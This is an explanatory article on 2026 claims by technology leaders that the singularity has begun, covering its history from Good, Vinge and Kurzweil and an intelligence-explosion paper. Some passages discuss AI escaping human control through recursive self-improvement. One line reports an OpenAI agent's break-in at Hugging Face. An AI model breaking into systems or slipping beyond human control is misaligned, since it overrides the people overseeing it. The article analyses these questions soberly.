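# Has the singularity begun? The claim technology leaders made in 2026

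## What Fortune reported and what "singularity" means

Technologists use "the Singularity" to mean a hypothesised turning point after which artificial intelligence (AI) drives change faster than humans can follow or predict. For decades, mainly futurists and science fiction writers discussed it, and they placed it some way in the future. In 2026, several leaders of large technology companies said it had already begun.

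On 21 November 2026 the American business magazine *Fortune* published *Welcome to the singularity*, by its AI editor, Jeremy Kahn. His main claim is that Silicon Valley's leaders believe the singularity has begun. The article opens with Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, who told their investors in August that the world had entered the Singularity on 1 January. Elon Musk has said much the same, as have Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind, was more careful and said humanity was only in the "foothills" of the singularity.

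The article shares its title with a package of pieces for the magazine's December 2026/January 2027 issue. *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), another part of the package, collects short views from six executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers, including Altman. It groups them under three questions: whether people can align AI with human values, whether people should merge their brains with it, and whether it will ever be conscious. It does not include a question about whether the Singularity has begun.

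Kahn does not endorse the leaders' claim. He writes that something seems to be happening, and borrows a line from a 1967 Buffalo Springfield song to add that nobody is clear what. He says that what the Singularity is, and whether we are in it, "may be a matter of interpretation". The only thing he puts beyond debate is that change has accelerated extraordinarily and that AI has a part in it. This is much weaker than the headline, and even this does not hold equally everywhere. Kahn also cites a McKinsey survey, which *AI is moving fast. Can companies keep up?* (Estrada, 2026) reported for *Fortune* two days later. Only about 37% of respondents said AI had helped their organisation's earnings, and most of those said it had helped only a little.

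In the same letter that announced the Singularity, the Collisons called it a "fuzzy and perhaps overworked" term. The writers who shaped the idea between the 1950s and 2005 had different events in mind, and some of today's disagreement comes from those differences.

### Where the word comes from

Kahn traces the word's popularity to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) credited the word to the mathematician John von Neumann and the mechanism to the statistician I. J. Good.

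Von Neumann left no text on the subject. After he died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote a memoir of him, *John von Neumann* (1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Both seemed to be heading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in one sentence, without dating it or mentioning thinking machines. The sentence directly follows von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose its interest in science altogether.

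In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/*x* grows without bound near *x* = 0. An *essential* singularity, a term from complex analysis, is a worse case in which the function approaches no single value near the point, not even infinity. Ulam does not say whether von Neumann meant the technical term. If he did, his phrase emphasizes the breakdown of prediction more than speed.

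The paper usually cited for the idea of an intelligence explosion is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design a better machine than any human could, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good was not quite the first to expect machines to surpass people. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting thinking machines soon "to outstrip our feeble powers", and finds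 Good describing his own idea as early as 1959.

It is fairly clear what would count as arrival here, namely somebody building the ultraintelligent machine. Good thought it more probable than not that this would happen within the twentieth century. It did not, although his expectation that the design would use "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up well. He declined to guess what would come afterwards, because ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones on principles of their own.

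Good wrote of an ultraintelligent machine. People now use the term *superintelligence* for AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Recursive self-improvement* is the process in Good's argument, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by recursive self-improvement. In his account, superintelligence comes first and the explosion follows. But recursive self-improvement might start earlier, with AI that does only part of the work of building its successor, and then lead to superintelligence.

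Recursive self-improvement also need not end in an explosion. If one generation of AI needs 12 months to build the next, and every later generation needs half as long as the one before, the waits are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their total never passes 24 months. Infinitely many generations would then arrive within two years, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. In practice, something physical, such as chips or electricity, runs short first. If each generation instead needs 50% longer than the one before, the waits grow from 12 months to 18, then 27, and progress slows down even though AI is still building better AI. Good's argument gives a reason to think the loop can exist, but it doesn't establish the ratio between one wait and the next.

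### Vinge's version

In an essay for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge tied the word "singularity" to smarter-than-human entities creating still smarter ones. He described four ways the first of these entities might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks might do so together with their users, or people might become superhuman through very close links with computers or through biology. Once something smarter than humans drives progress, he argued, progress will go much faster and will include creating still smarter entities at still shorter intervals. Vinge compared this with the step from animals to humans. Natural selection has to test solutions in the world, while people can test them in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected the next step to be as large, and wrote that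 past it "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

He predicted that superhuman intelligence would come within thirty years. Because enthusiasts had already been saying "thirty years" for three decades, he added specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge also described what people would see, which makes his essay the most useful of the old texts for judging the new claims. As the Singularity approached, automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, and a shrinking elite would do the truly productive work. Radical ideas would become commonplace in perhaps eighteen months instead of decades, and so would the idea of the Singularity. Vinge expected the arrival to be faster than any previous technical revolution, with a trigger that might surprise even the researchers responsible. He thought the human era could be over a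 month or two later, or even a day or two. A payments company would be unlikely to still be writing to its investors eight months after a Singularity like that. Much of what the leaders pointed to in 2026 looks more like Vinge's signs of approach.

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. He remarked that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of normal progress, only faster, which Vinge did not accept as the same thing. Without superhuman intelligence, he wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". *Fortune*'s working definition, a turning point when AI drives technological change faster than humans can keep up, comes close to describing that glut. By Kahn's account, Clark quoted Vinge as defining the Singularity by the pace of science. In Vinge's 1993 essay, at least, that pace is a consequence of superhuman intelligence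 and is not enough by itself.

Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work. The world would have very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". People would probably remember the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

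### Kurzweil's date

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized Vinge's term in his bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted that the Singularity would arrive around 2045, and that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge could not tell its conversation from a person's.

The later date comes from a calculation about hardware, which AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed from the book. In the early 2030s, a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. The world will by then be spending at least 10¹² dollars a year on computing, which is 10⁹ lots of a thousand dollars. So each year will add at least

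10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations per second,

and 10²⁶ is also Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains put together. The world would then be adding one humanity's worth of computing power every year. Kurzweil does not call this the Singularity. He waits until the mid-2040s, when a thousand dollars alone will buy 10²⁶ computations per second and each year's new machines will come to 10³⁵, a billion times the human total.

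AI Impacts found no good reason for Kurzweil to set the threshold at a billion times humanity's brainpower. If matching all of humanity's brainpower every year would disrupt history, the date should be the early 2030s. If it would not, it is unclear why the disruption would come at a billion times that amount. A quantity that keeps doubling at fixed intervals becomes enormous, but its curve has no break at any date, so any "singular" point on it is one that somebody chose. AI Impacts also objected that Kurzweil expects the software to be ready in time because understanding of the brain is growing exponentially, but never works out in years how that growth compares with the hardware's.

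The press tends to simplify Kurzweil's definition. Kahn writes that Kurzweil saw the Singularity as the moment AI exceeds humanity's collective intelligence, and Oreskovic (2026), in *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles*, gave nearly the same definition in *Fortune*. But by the book's own numbers, the computing power to match humanity arrives more than a decade before the Singularity. Kurzweil wanted to see much more than that by 2045. At a summit in 2006, he spoke of change so fast and deep that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history" (CNN Money, *Readying a radical business plan*, 2006). In practical terms he meant reversing ageing and illness and ending pollution, hunger and poverty, and nothing of that kind has happened in 2026.

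Kurzweil predicted that humans will merge with their machines, which Vinge had treated as only a possible route to the singularity. The subtitle of Kurzweil's book is *When Humans Transcend Biology*, and the publicity for its sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, describes people connecting their brains to the cloud and raising their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. At 78, he advises Subsense, a start-up planning a brain-computer interface that would require users to snort nanoparticles.

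The forecasts disagree about the date as well as the event. Good's deadline passed a quarter of a century ago. Vinge's range ends in 2030. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century, which extends a few years past Vinge's range. If the leaders are right that the Singularity began in 2026, it began within Vinge's range and nearly two decades before Kurzweil's date.

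### Four senses of the word

People who argue about whether the Singularity has begun often mean different events by the word. Four senses cover nearly all the uses in the current debate.

- (a) *A break in long-term trends.* Something that has grown along a steady path for decades, such as economic output or the number of new firms, leaves that path and stays off it. Statistics can settle this, given a few years of them.
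- (b) *Science moving faster than people can follow.* AI produces discoveries more quickly than human experts can check, understand and use them. The measure here is a gap between two speeds, so it can open because the machines are fast or because the people are slow.
- (c) *A runaway loop.* AI improves AI, each round makes the next one quicker or larger, and an intelligence explosion results. The evidence for this has to come mostly from the places that build AI.
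- (d) *A point beyond which prediction fails.* Past it, knowledge of how the world worked before is no guide. This is the hardest to test, because forecasts fail all the time for duller reasons.

Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reports it, mixes (a) and (d). Good's argument is about (c). Vinge treats (c) as the cause and (d) as the result, and does not count (a) alone as a singularity. The rupture Kurzweil describes is (a) on an immense scale. The Collisons used the word mainly in sense (a). They cited faster AI adoption and rising firm creation as evidence of a major shift, according to Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* (2026). They also wrote that Stripe had been operating on that basis since January. A company can do that with a break in trend, but it is hard to see how it could with a singularity in sense (d), which would leave it nothing to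 plan on.

The same facts can satisfy one sense of "singularity" without satisfying another. Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of US Census data that found a 20% spike in one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. The institute attributes the spike to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, which let a founder manage without staff. If the institute is right and the rise lasts, AI has caused a break in trend, which satisfies sense (a), at least for this one series.

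It is not evidence for or against sense (c). Human engineers could have built those agents by ordinary research, without help from AI, and then stopped developing them for good. People would still use the finished product to found companies, perhaps for years, and the Census figures would look the same. Electric motors, for example, transformed factories without designing their own successors. To find out whether a runaway loop is under way, one has to examine how AI companies make their models and whether each generation shortens the work on the next by more than the previous generation did.

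Conversely, (c) could be true before (a), because a self-improvement loop could run inside one laboratory for months before any economic statistic changed. (b) does not require (c) either. An AI system that writes proofs faster than mathematicians can read them has outpaced the mathematicians, even if it cannot improve itself.

### The 2026 statements

*Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026) broke the news of the Collisons' letter in Axios on the day Stripe sent it. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covered Altman's remark in *Fortune*. Kahn reported the other statements. The last column gives the sense of "singularity" that fits each speaker's reported words, where they are clear enough to tell.

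| Date | Speaker | Occasion | Reported by | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Elon Musk | Public statement | Kahn | Not specified |
| July 2026 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Podcast appearance | Quiroz-Gutierrez | Not specified |
| 19 August 2026 | Patrick and John Collison, Stripe | Letter to investors | Primack and Lawler | (a) |
| October 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | Remarks to the International Monetary Fund | Kahn | (b) |
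| By 21 November 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Stanford University podcast | Kahn | Not specified ("foothills") |

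## The case that it has begun: Stripe, Musk, Altman and Clark

Only the Collisons and Clark offer much of an argument for the claim. The Collisons point to a chart of new businesses, and Clark gave a whole lecture. Musk and Altman have mostly asserted it on podcasts and in short posts, so readers have to infer what they mean from their other statements.

### Stripe: the chart and the letter

The Collisons grew surer of their date as the year went on. When they published Stripe's annual letter on 24 February, they said only that the first quarter of 2026 might prove to be "the first quarter of the singularity", according to TBPN Digest's *Stripe Collison brothers reveal 34% growth, tender offer* (2026). On 29 April, Patrick Collison opened the company's conference by calling the date "day 119 of the singularity". He told the audience he was being "a bit tongue in cheek", "but only a bit",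 according to Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote*. He then showed a previously unpublished chart of the number of new businesses launching on Stripe each month since 2019. The number jumps at the start of the pandemic, stays at the higher level, and turns sharply upwards from the beginning of 2026.

Stripe (2026) adopted the joke as its official position in a letter to investors on 19 August, signed by the Collisons and Will Gaybrick, Stripe's president of technology and business. They chose the date they gave for the singularity's start in retrospect, to mark a change in trend rather than a particular event. They also distanced themselves from the "millenarian forecasts" that usually come with the word. They "simply saw a large inflection in long-run trends", which is sense (a), and their one example is the rate of new business formation.

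Stripe is well placed to notice such a break. More than five million businesses use it, so a change in how many people start companies should show up in its data well before it shows up in official statistics. The Collisons also don't need a theory of where AI is heading to see whether the line has turned.

But their chart contains two breaks. The number of new businesses jumped in 2020 and, as Collison pointed out, never returned to the old baseline. That was also a lasting departure from a long-term trend, and people don't call the pandemic a singularity. So sense (a) must also require either that AI caused the break or that the rise keeps getting steeper. Collison called the 2026 rise "parabolic", which suggests the second, although he was speaking after only four months of it. The chart also can't show whether more people are starting firms or more new firms are choosing Stripe. The founders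 wrote that what suits human developers, such as easy setup, also suits AI agents. If agents now build many new companies' websites and tend to pick Stripe for payments, the line would rise even if the number of new firms worldwide did not.

Much of what Stripe did differently because of the singularity concerns selling to software instead of people. At the April conference, Gaybrick had one AI agent put an app on the internet, using a new Stripe product that lets agents sign up for hosting and databases. A second agent, from a rival AI company, then bought a $2 review from the app. He called the payment "fully autonomous", though he had to approve it with his thumbprint first. In the August letter, the founders gave two broader aims: to spread AI through the economy faster, and to keep it from concentrating economic power by helping small new companies compete with established ones.

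The letter's immediate purpose was to announce that Stripe was buying OpenRouter, its largest acquisition so far. Primack and Lawler put the price at more than $8 billion, mostly in Stripe stock. OpenRouter lets developers send requests to any major AI model, regardless of provider, and charges by the token, a small chunk of text. The founders argue that Stripe grew because every developer needed a simple way to manage revenue, and that every developer will now also need a simple way to manage machine intelligence, which is expensive, differs from model to model, and changes all the time. They therefore expect that businesses will have to weigh the cost and return of each unit of intelligence, as they already do with capital.

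The founders also used the singularity to defend staying private, which they called "a growing advantage". They wrote that the world is becoming harder to predict, so every company will need deft steering, and that Stripe's ownership lets it hold a long-term course. Primack and Lawler took this to mean that any public share offering remains on hold indefinitely. They also reported that Stripe told investors that being private lets it make acquisitions without diluting their shares, and TechSpot's *Stripe says the "singularity" began eight months ago* (2026) repeated this. In the letter, however, the founders credit the payments business's profits for Stripe's ability to make acquisitions without dilution. They base their case for private ownership on unpredictability, and only in this argument do they rely on something like sense (d), a point past which prediction fails. But an investor who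 can't tell what the world will look like in three years also has a good reason to want shares that are easy to sell.

Very little of this requires a singularity, since a company would build the same products and buy the same firm if it merely expected AI agents to become important customers soon. Stripe's letter would mean nearly the same thing if it said "the AI boom" instead of "the singularity", so its claim is the least dramatic of the four and the easiest to accept.

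### Musk: a point of no return

Musk made the claim months before Altman or Clark. In January he announced that "we have entered the Singularity" and named 2026 as its year (Electrek, 2026). He came closest to defining it on *Moonshots*, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis's podcast, around the time his AI company, xAI, closed a $20 billion funding round. There he described it as "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon" and said AI was already growing exponentially because algorithms, chips and data were all improving (LaPresse, 2026).

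An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from inside which nothing can escape. According to general relativity, someone falling into a large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it. The singularity lies further in, but once across, the traveller can no longer avoid it. On this reading, Musk is claiming that nobody can turn back now, which is stronger than his slogans and could be true even if life in 2026 looks perfectly normal. The claim combines sense (c), a runaway loop, with a bit of (d). It is also very hard to test, because it concerns what people will be unable to do later, and a quiet year fits it as well as a dramatic one.

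Musk has not used the word consistently. On 31 January he responded to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post to one another, by writing that it was "just the very early stages of the singularity". He added that humanity was using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power (Fortune, 2026), a measure by which every year so far would count as very early.

He returned to the subject in July, when he replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post about recent AI advances, including an OpenAI agent's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. He later wrote, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes this second post, and IT之家's *马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识：人类已迈入AI奇点时代* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates it to 31 July.

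The first sentence of that post is true, but the second doesn't follow from it. Machines have been superhuman at arithmetic for most of a century and at chess since the 1990s. Being superhuman at nearly everything, or at building AI in particular, would matter, but Musk claims neither here. His forecasting record also weakens his case. Electrek notes that in 2024 he predicted that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it didn't.

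### Altman: the gentle version

In an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." His evidence was mostly his own experience. About a decade ago, in OpenAI's early days, he and his colleagues talked about superintelligent AI over lunch without expecting to see it themselves. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying they were now in the moment they used to discuss "in a very not-serious way". He said he had begun, for the first time in more than ten years, to think about what he might do after superintelligence.

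He didn't say what he meant by the word, and journalists defined it differently. ABC News explained the singularity as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself, and Quiroz-Gutierrez as AI that surpasses humans. IT之家 gave the most alarming definition, the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can monitor and control it. IT之家 also reports a more checkable estimate from Altman, that AI can already automate about 30–40% of the work people do. Automating that much would be a very large change, but the estimate describes what AI could take over, and employers may hand over much less or take years to do it.

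The best guide to Altman's meaning is "The Gentle Singularity", an essay he posted on his blog in June 2025. He wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon, an image Musk used seven months later. As Quiroz-Gutierrez summarises it, the essay's main idea is that the transformation comes gradually, because people get used to each new capability. Altman described AI tools that help researchers build better AI as a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement. He also predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems able to work out novel insights.

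That prediction held up well. Axios reported that in the week after the podcast, OpenAI was briefing officials in Washington about Astra, a model that had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The July remark can therefore be read as an update to what Altman said in 2025, when he claimed that the process had started and named a sign to look for. A year later, that sign had appeared. This is a better argument than the one he gave on the podcast.

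A gentle singularity has no clear boundary. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that if it arrives gradually, while people stay in control and daily life looks normal, each new capability can pass for another sign of it. It is hard to imagine anything Altman could have seen in 2026, short of AI progress stopping, that would have made him say it hadn't begun. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, complains in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that the essay never defines the term. He also asks why the podcast remark was news, since Musk had been making the same claim all along.

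The essay fits sense (a) best, though it also describes an early, partial form of (c). It leaves out the suddenness that made Vinge's version frightening. Altman was already talking about his next project.

### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Of the four, only Clark makes a complete argument. He presented it in the Per Jacobsson lecture on 17 October in Bangkok, to economists, bankers and officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. He published the text as "Inside the Event Horizon" in issue 477 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026).

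He told the audience that the singularity is the point at which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up (sense (b)), and that 2026 had brought "convincing evidence" that it had begun. Clark sharpens this definition in later issues of the newsletter. *Import AI 480* calls it the period when progress is faster than people can make sense of it. *Import AI 482* adds an example: people may spend tens or hundreds of times longer understanding this year's machine-written mathematics than the machines spent producing it.

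The argument starts from a problem familiar to the economists in the room, which is that good ideas seem to be getting harder to find. Countries have therefore had to employ more and more researchers to keep up the same pace of progress. Clark first argues that AI now assists with and extends research work that only people used to do, and has begun to automate parts of it.

This is visible first in software. He said AI systems are now more capable and efficient than the vast majority of software engineers, and one person can write programs that used to take a team. He mentioned that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He also said the skill needed to write good code can be used to find ways to break into other people's, so the benefits and dangers arrived together. He expects the same in other fields.

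Next, Clark argued that what happened to software will happen to science, and has started to. He gave examples from mathematics, biology and laboratory robotics, but put more weight on the fact that the same general-purpose model does the work in most of them. A mathematician who gets better at proofs doesn't become a better virologist, but an improvement to a model that serves many sciences can reach all of them at about the same time. This is the most distinctive step in the lecture, and I think many listeners would find it the hardest to dismiss, because earlier research tools mostly improved one field at a time.

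He supported the step with test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the best score rose from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7%, and on the FrontierMath problems it rose from 2% to 94%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) checked the figures and noted that the 67.7% is a score with tools and the 94% leaves out a separate top tier of 43 problems. The rise is still steep with these qualifications. But scores on set problems show that AI can do the work, while Clark's claim is about how fast results arrive and whether people can absorb them.

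Clark then argued that extending the frontier of knowledge takes creative problem-solving, so an AI that succeeds at it should be able to do the same in many other domains, including AI research itself. He said this "could have an explosive effect on innovation". Here Clark introduced the runaway loop of sense (c), as a possible consequence.

Clark had been less sure of this a few months earlier. In *Import AI 467*, published that summer, he discussed an experiment in which AI agents handled the engineering of two research projects well but produced nothing original, and he warned that "the singularity could be delayed". In the issue just before the lecture, after AI did well on a new test of research taste, he wrote that full recursive self-improvement would more likely become possible in 2027 than in 2028, his earlier guess. So when he announced the singularity in sense (b), he still expected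 the singularity in sense (c) to come later.

The last part of the argument is that AI scientists can be copied. Clark had introduced himself by saying that there was one of him and that he had taken almost 40 years to make. A new group of human specialists takes 10 or 15 years to train and costs millions of dollars, but once an AI scientist exists, anyone with enough computing power can immediately run another copy. Citing UNESCO, he said the world has about ten million scientists. If there were a billion virtual scientists, each human scientist would direct a hundred of them, and if there were ten billion, each would direct a thousand. All of science should then speed up, and so should the economy, because research supplies the ideas that drive growth. Anthropic's own modelling, on favourable assumptions, projects that American output will reach $44 trillion by 2030.

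A hundred times as many researchers would not necessarily make a hundred times as much progress. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two to find and eight to test in patients. If AI scientists cut the first part to nothing, the drug still takes eight years, so the process is only 1.25 times as fast, no matter how many copies are at work. Clark acknowledged this, telling the audience that an avalanche of proposed drugs is of little use if only a handful can be tested. Copies may also share blind spots, so a thousand of them could be worth much less than a thousand different people. Mathematics avoids delays from testing almost entirely because it needs no patients or laboratories, which may be why Clark's best examples come from that field.

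His evidence also falls short of his announcement. He says "The singularity is here", but most of the lecture describes what AI scientists will do "in the coming years". His most direct evidence for sense (b) is a brief remark, late in the lecture, that mathematicians are already spending their time decoding what AI has found. That is a real case of discoveries coming faster than people can understand them, but it covers only one field, and extending it to science as a whole is still a forecast.

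### What Clark asked governments to do

Clark said he had spent ten years telling governments to build power stations and data centres, but few had listened. As a result, the capacity is now mainly in the United States, China and, increasingly, the Middle East. He expects the next shortage to be in laboratories, scientific instruments and robots, since a billion virtual scientists would soon run out of places to do experiments. He urged governments to build these now and to get discoveries from the laboratory to the clinic, the factory and the field faster. Developing countries that supply raw materials could build testing facilities and overtake richer ones.

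His advice to poor countries was more frugal. He told Gita Bhatt, who interviewed him in *Bangkok* for the IMF's magazine, that if he were finance minister of a low-income country, he wouldn't spend on expensive power plants or data centres. He would put small sums into measuring the labour market and into work placements for graduates, and invest the rest in existing companies or in other ways of sharing in the supply chain's profits.

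In the other half of the lecture, Clark called for the strictest human oversight for AI in biology and said that AI research itself would probably need rules, because otherwise people could lose control of the technology. He asked scientists in each field to decide how much of what AI discovers people must understand before using it. In the interview, he said more specifically that governments should make companies disclose how they test their systems and keep them secure. Regulators could then learn which practices prevent harm and write narrower rules.

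He had been blunter on an IMF panel the day before. Kurtenbach (2026) reports, in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, that he complained that his children's toys face more regulation than "the literal superintelligence I work on at my day job" and said that companies alone cannot make these decisions. The lecture doesn't describe his work as superintelligence, and its argument doesn't depend on that claim.

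These requests seem inconsistent with his title, because nobody inside an event horizon can slow down or turn round. Clark called for "restraint" and for developing AI slowly and deliberately, and a month earlier Anthropic had proposed that the leading companies work out a coordinated way to pause. He evidently thinks that people can still choose how fast AI develops. He and Musk disagree on this, although they use the same metaphor.

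### Do the speakers profit from the claim?

All four claims are good for business. The Collisons were explaining an $8 billion purchase to shareholders who cannot sell on a stock exchange. *The silicon god delusion*, ftav's hostile commentary on the letter, calls these shareholders "locked-in", and TechSpot concluded that Stripe's singularity is "all about money". Even the hedged version in February came alongside an offer to buy employees' shares. Musk was raising money for xAI in January, and Electrek saw his later AI claims as a way to associate Tesla with the excitement about AI while its sales were falling. OpenAI depends on investors to keep paying for enormous amounts of computing power, and they are more likely to do so if they think a historic change is under way.

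Clark's financial interest is the clearest. When he spoke, Anthropic was preparing to go public, with the listing expected in November. 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a Chinese report on the lecture, cites reports that put the likely valuation at around $1.5 trillion, down from earlier hopes of about $2 trillion. *Forbes* estimated Clark's fortune at $15.5 billion in September, according to 字母榜's profile *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026).

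Marcus goes further and says that making outlandish claims is practically part of a modern chief executive's job. If he is right, such claims carry little information, and a small calculation shows how little. Suppose an executive would announce the singularity with 90% probability if it had begun, and with 60% probability if it hadn't, because the announcement pays either way. A listener who started at even odds should then move to

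0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

If the executive had no motive, and would make a false announcement only 10% of the time, the same words should leave the listener 90% confident that the claim is true. The figures are invented, but they show that a motive weakens testimony without turning it into evidence for the opposite.

The four leaders are also not independent witnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic are both customers of Stripe. In October, John Collison interviewed Altman on his podcast, Cheeky Pint, in the episode *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. People who do business together, read the same news and talk to one another can easily reach the same conclusion at the same time, whether or not it is true.

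A motive for making a claim doesn't settle whether it is true. The people with the most to gain also see unreleased models, so ignoring everyone with a stake would mean ignoring most of the people with direct knowledge. Some of what they say also doesn't help them sell their products. In the same conversation with Collison, Altman admitted that his industry had not done a good job of explaining why the potential downside of AI is worth it. Clark asked for rules that would bind his own company, though such rules can also suit a large company better than its smaller rivals.

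Clark's openness about his position also counts in his favour. In the preface to the published lecture, he describes himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people behind it, and says he is trying to be clear about his "culpability". He is talking about responsibility rather than money, and declaring an interest doesn't remove it, but his readers know he is involved. It also helps his case that his belief in AI predates his stake in Anthropic. According to 字母榜, he told a Bloomberg colleague in August 2016 that he had left his job there because AI mattered more than anything else. His stake therefore didn't cause his belief and, if anything, resulted from it, although someone who has bet a career on an idea may also be slow to notice evidence against it.

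The motive matters more for sense (c) than for senses (a) and (b), because outsiders testing (c) have to rely much more on the companies that would gain most from saying the singularity has begun. They can test (a) and (b) without trusting Stripe or Anthropic, since anyone can count new firms or read a proof.

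## The case that it has not begun

People who reject the claim disagree with one another at least as much as with Musk or Altman. Some expect the singularity within a few years and want governments to start preparing. Others think AI is a powerful technology of a familiar kind, like electricity, and that technology leaders have confused what AI models can do with what people have done with them.

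### Hassabis's foothills

On 19 May 2026, Hassabis closed the keynote at Google I/O, Google's annual developer conference, by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." The keynote had until then been more than two hours of product announcements. The line was deliberate. A few hours later, he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he and his colleagues had "debated it back and forth". He repeated it at Stanford, where he predicted that in ten years people will realise they were standing in the foothills now, as the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported in June. Stanford described him as chief executive of Google DeepMind, as did Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* in August. Kahn's article in November calls him chairman, so he may have changed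 jobs in the autumn.

By his own definition, Hassabis agrees with Altman that the singularity has begun, though most people would take "foothills" to mean "not yet". He told Albergotti that the singularity "means the era that we're in". This year had felt to him like the beginning because AI agents and coding tools were starting to work properly and AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. He still puts the main event in the future. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive in four years or sooner, and that society has only a few years to prepare.

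At Stanford he also said AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, AGI's would take about a decade. No economy has ever changed that fast, but a decade is still far slower than Vinge's singularity, which could end the human era in a month or two.

### The intelligence explosion paper

On 28 September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed case for "near, but not yet" in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors include Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, the authors wrote in a personal capacity.

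The paper gives a rough speed for sense (c), an intelligence explosion in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. It focuses on software, such as algorithms, training data and code, because a company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, but has to wait for factories to produce better chips.

The loop begins when AI systems are good enough at research to act as extra researchers, and this first addition alone could be enormous. The authors estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the authors count as a researcher's working day. If expert-level models cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of

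10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers,

or 20 million. The authors allow for being wrong by a factor of ten either way, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands.

Several things could keep all these researchers from causing an intelligence explosion. New ideas may get harder to find, as they have in many other fields. Experiments need chips and data, which may run short. Some research tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest. And some steps take a long time no matter who does the research, such as training runs, which can last three months or more.

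The authors have the most evidence on the first of these obstacles, the difficulty of finding ideas. They measure it by the returns to research effort, *r*, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, an *r* above 1 means each improvement adds enough research effort to bring the next one sooner, while an *r* below 1 means progress slows. Estimates from three subfields of AI research put *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9.

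Using the average figures for those subfields, the authors calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the current pace, nine of them take

4.5 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + … + 0.76⁸) ≈ 17 months.

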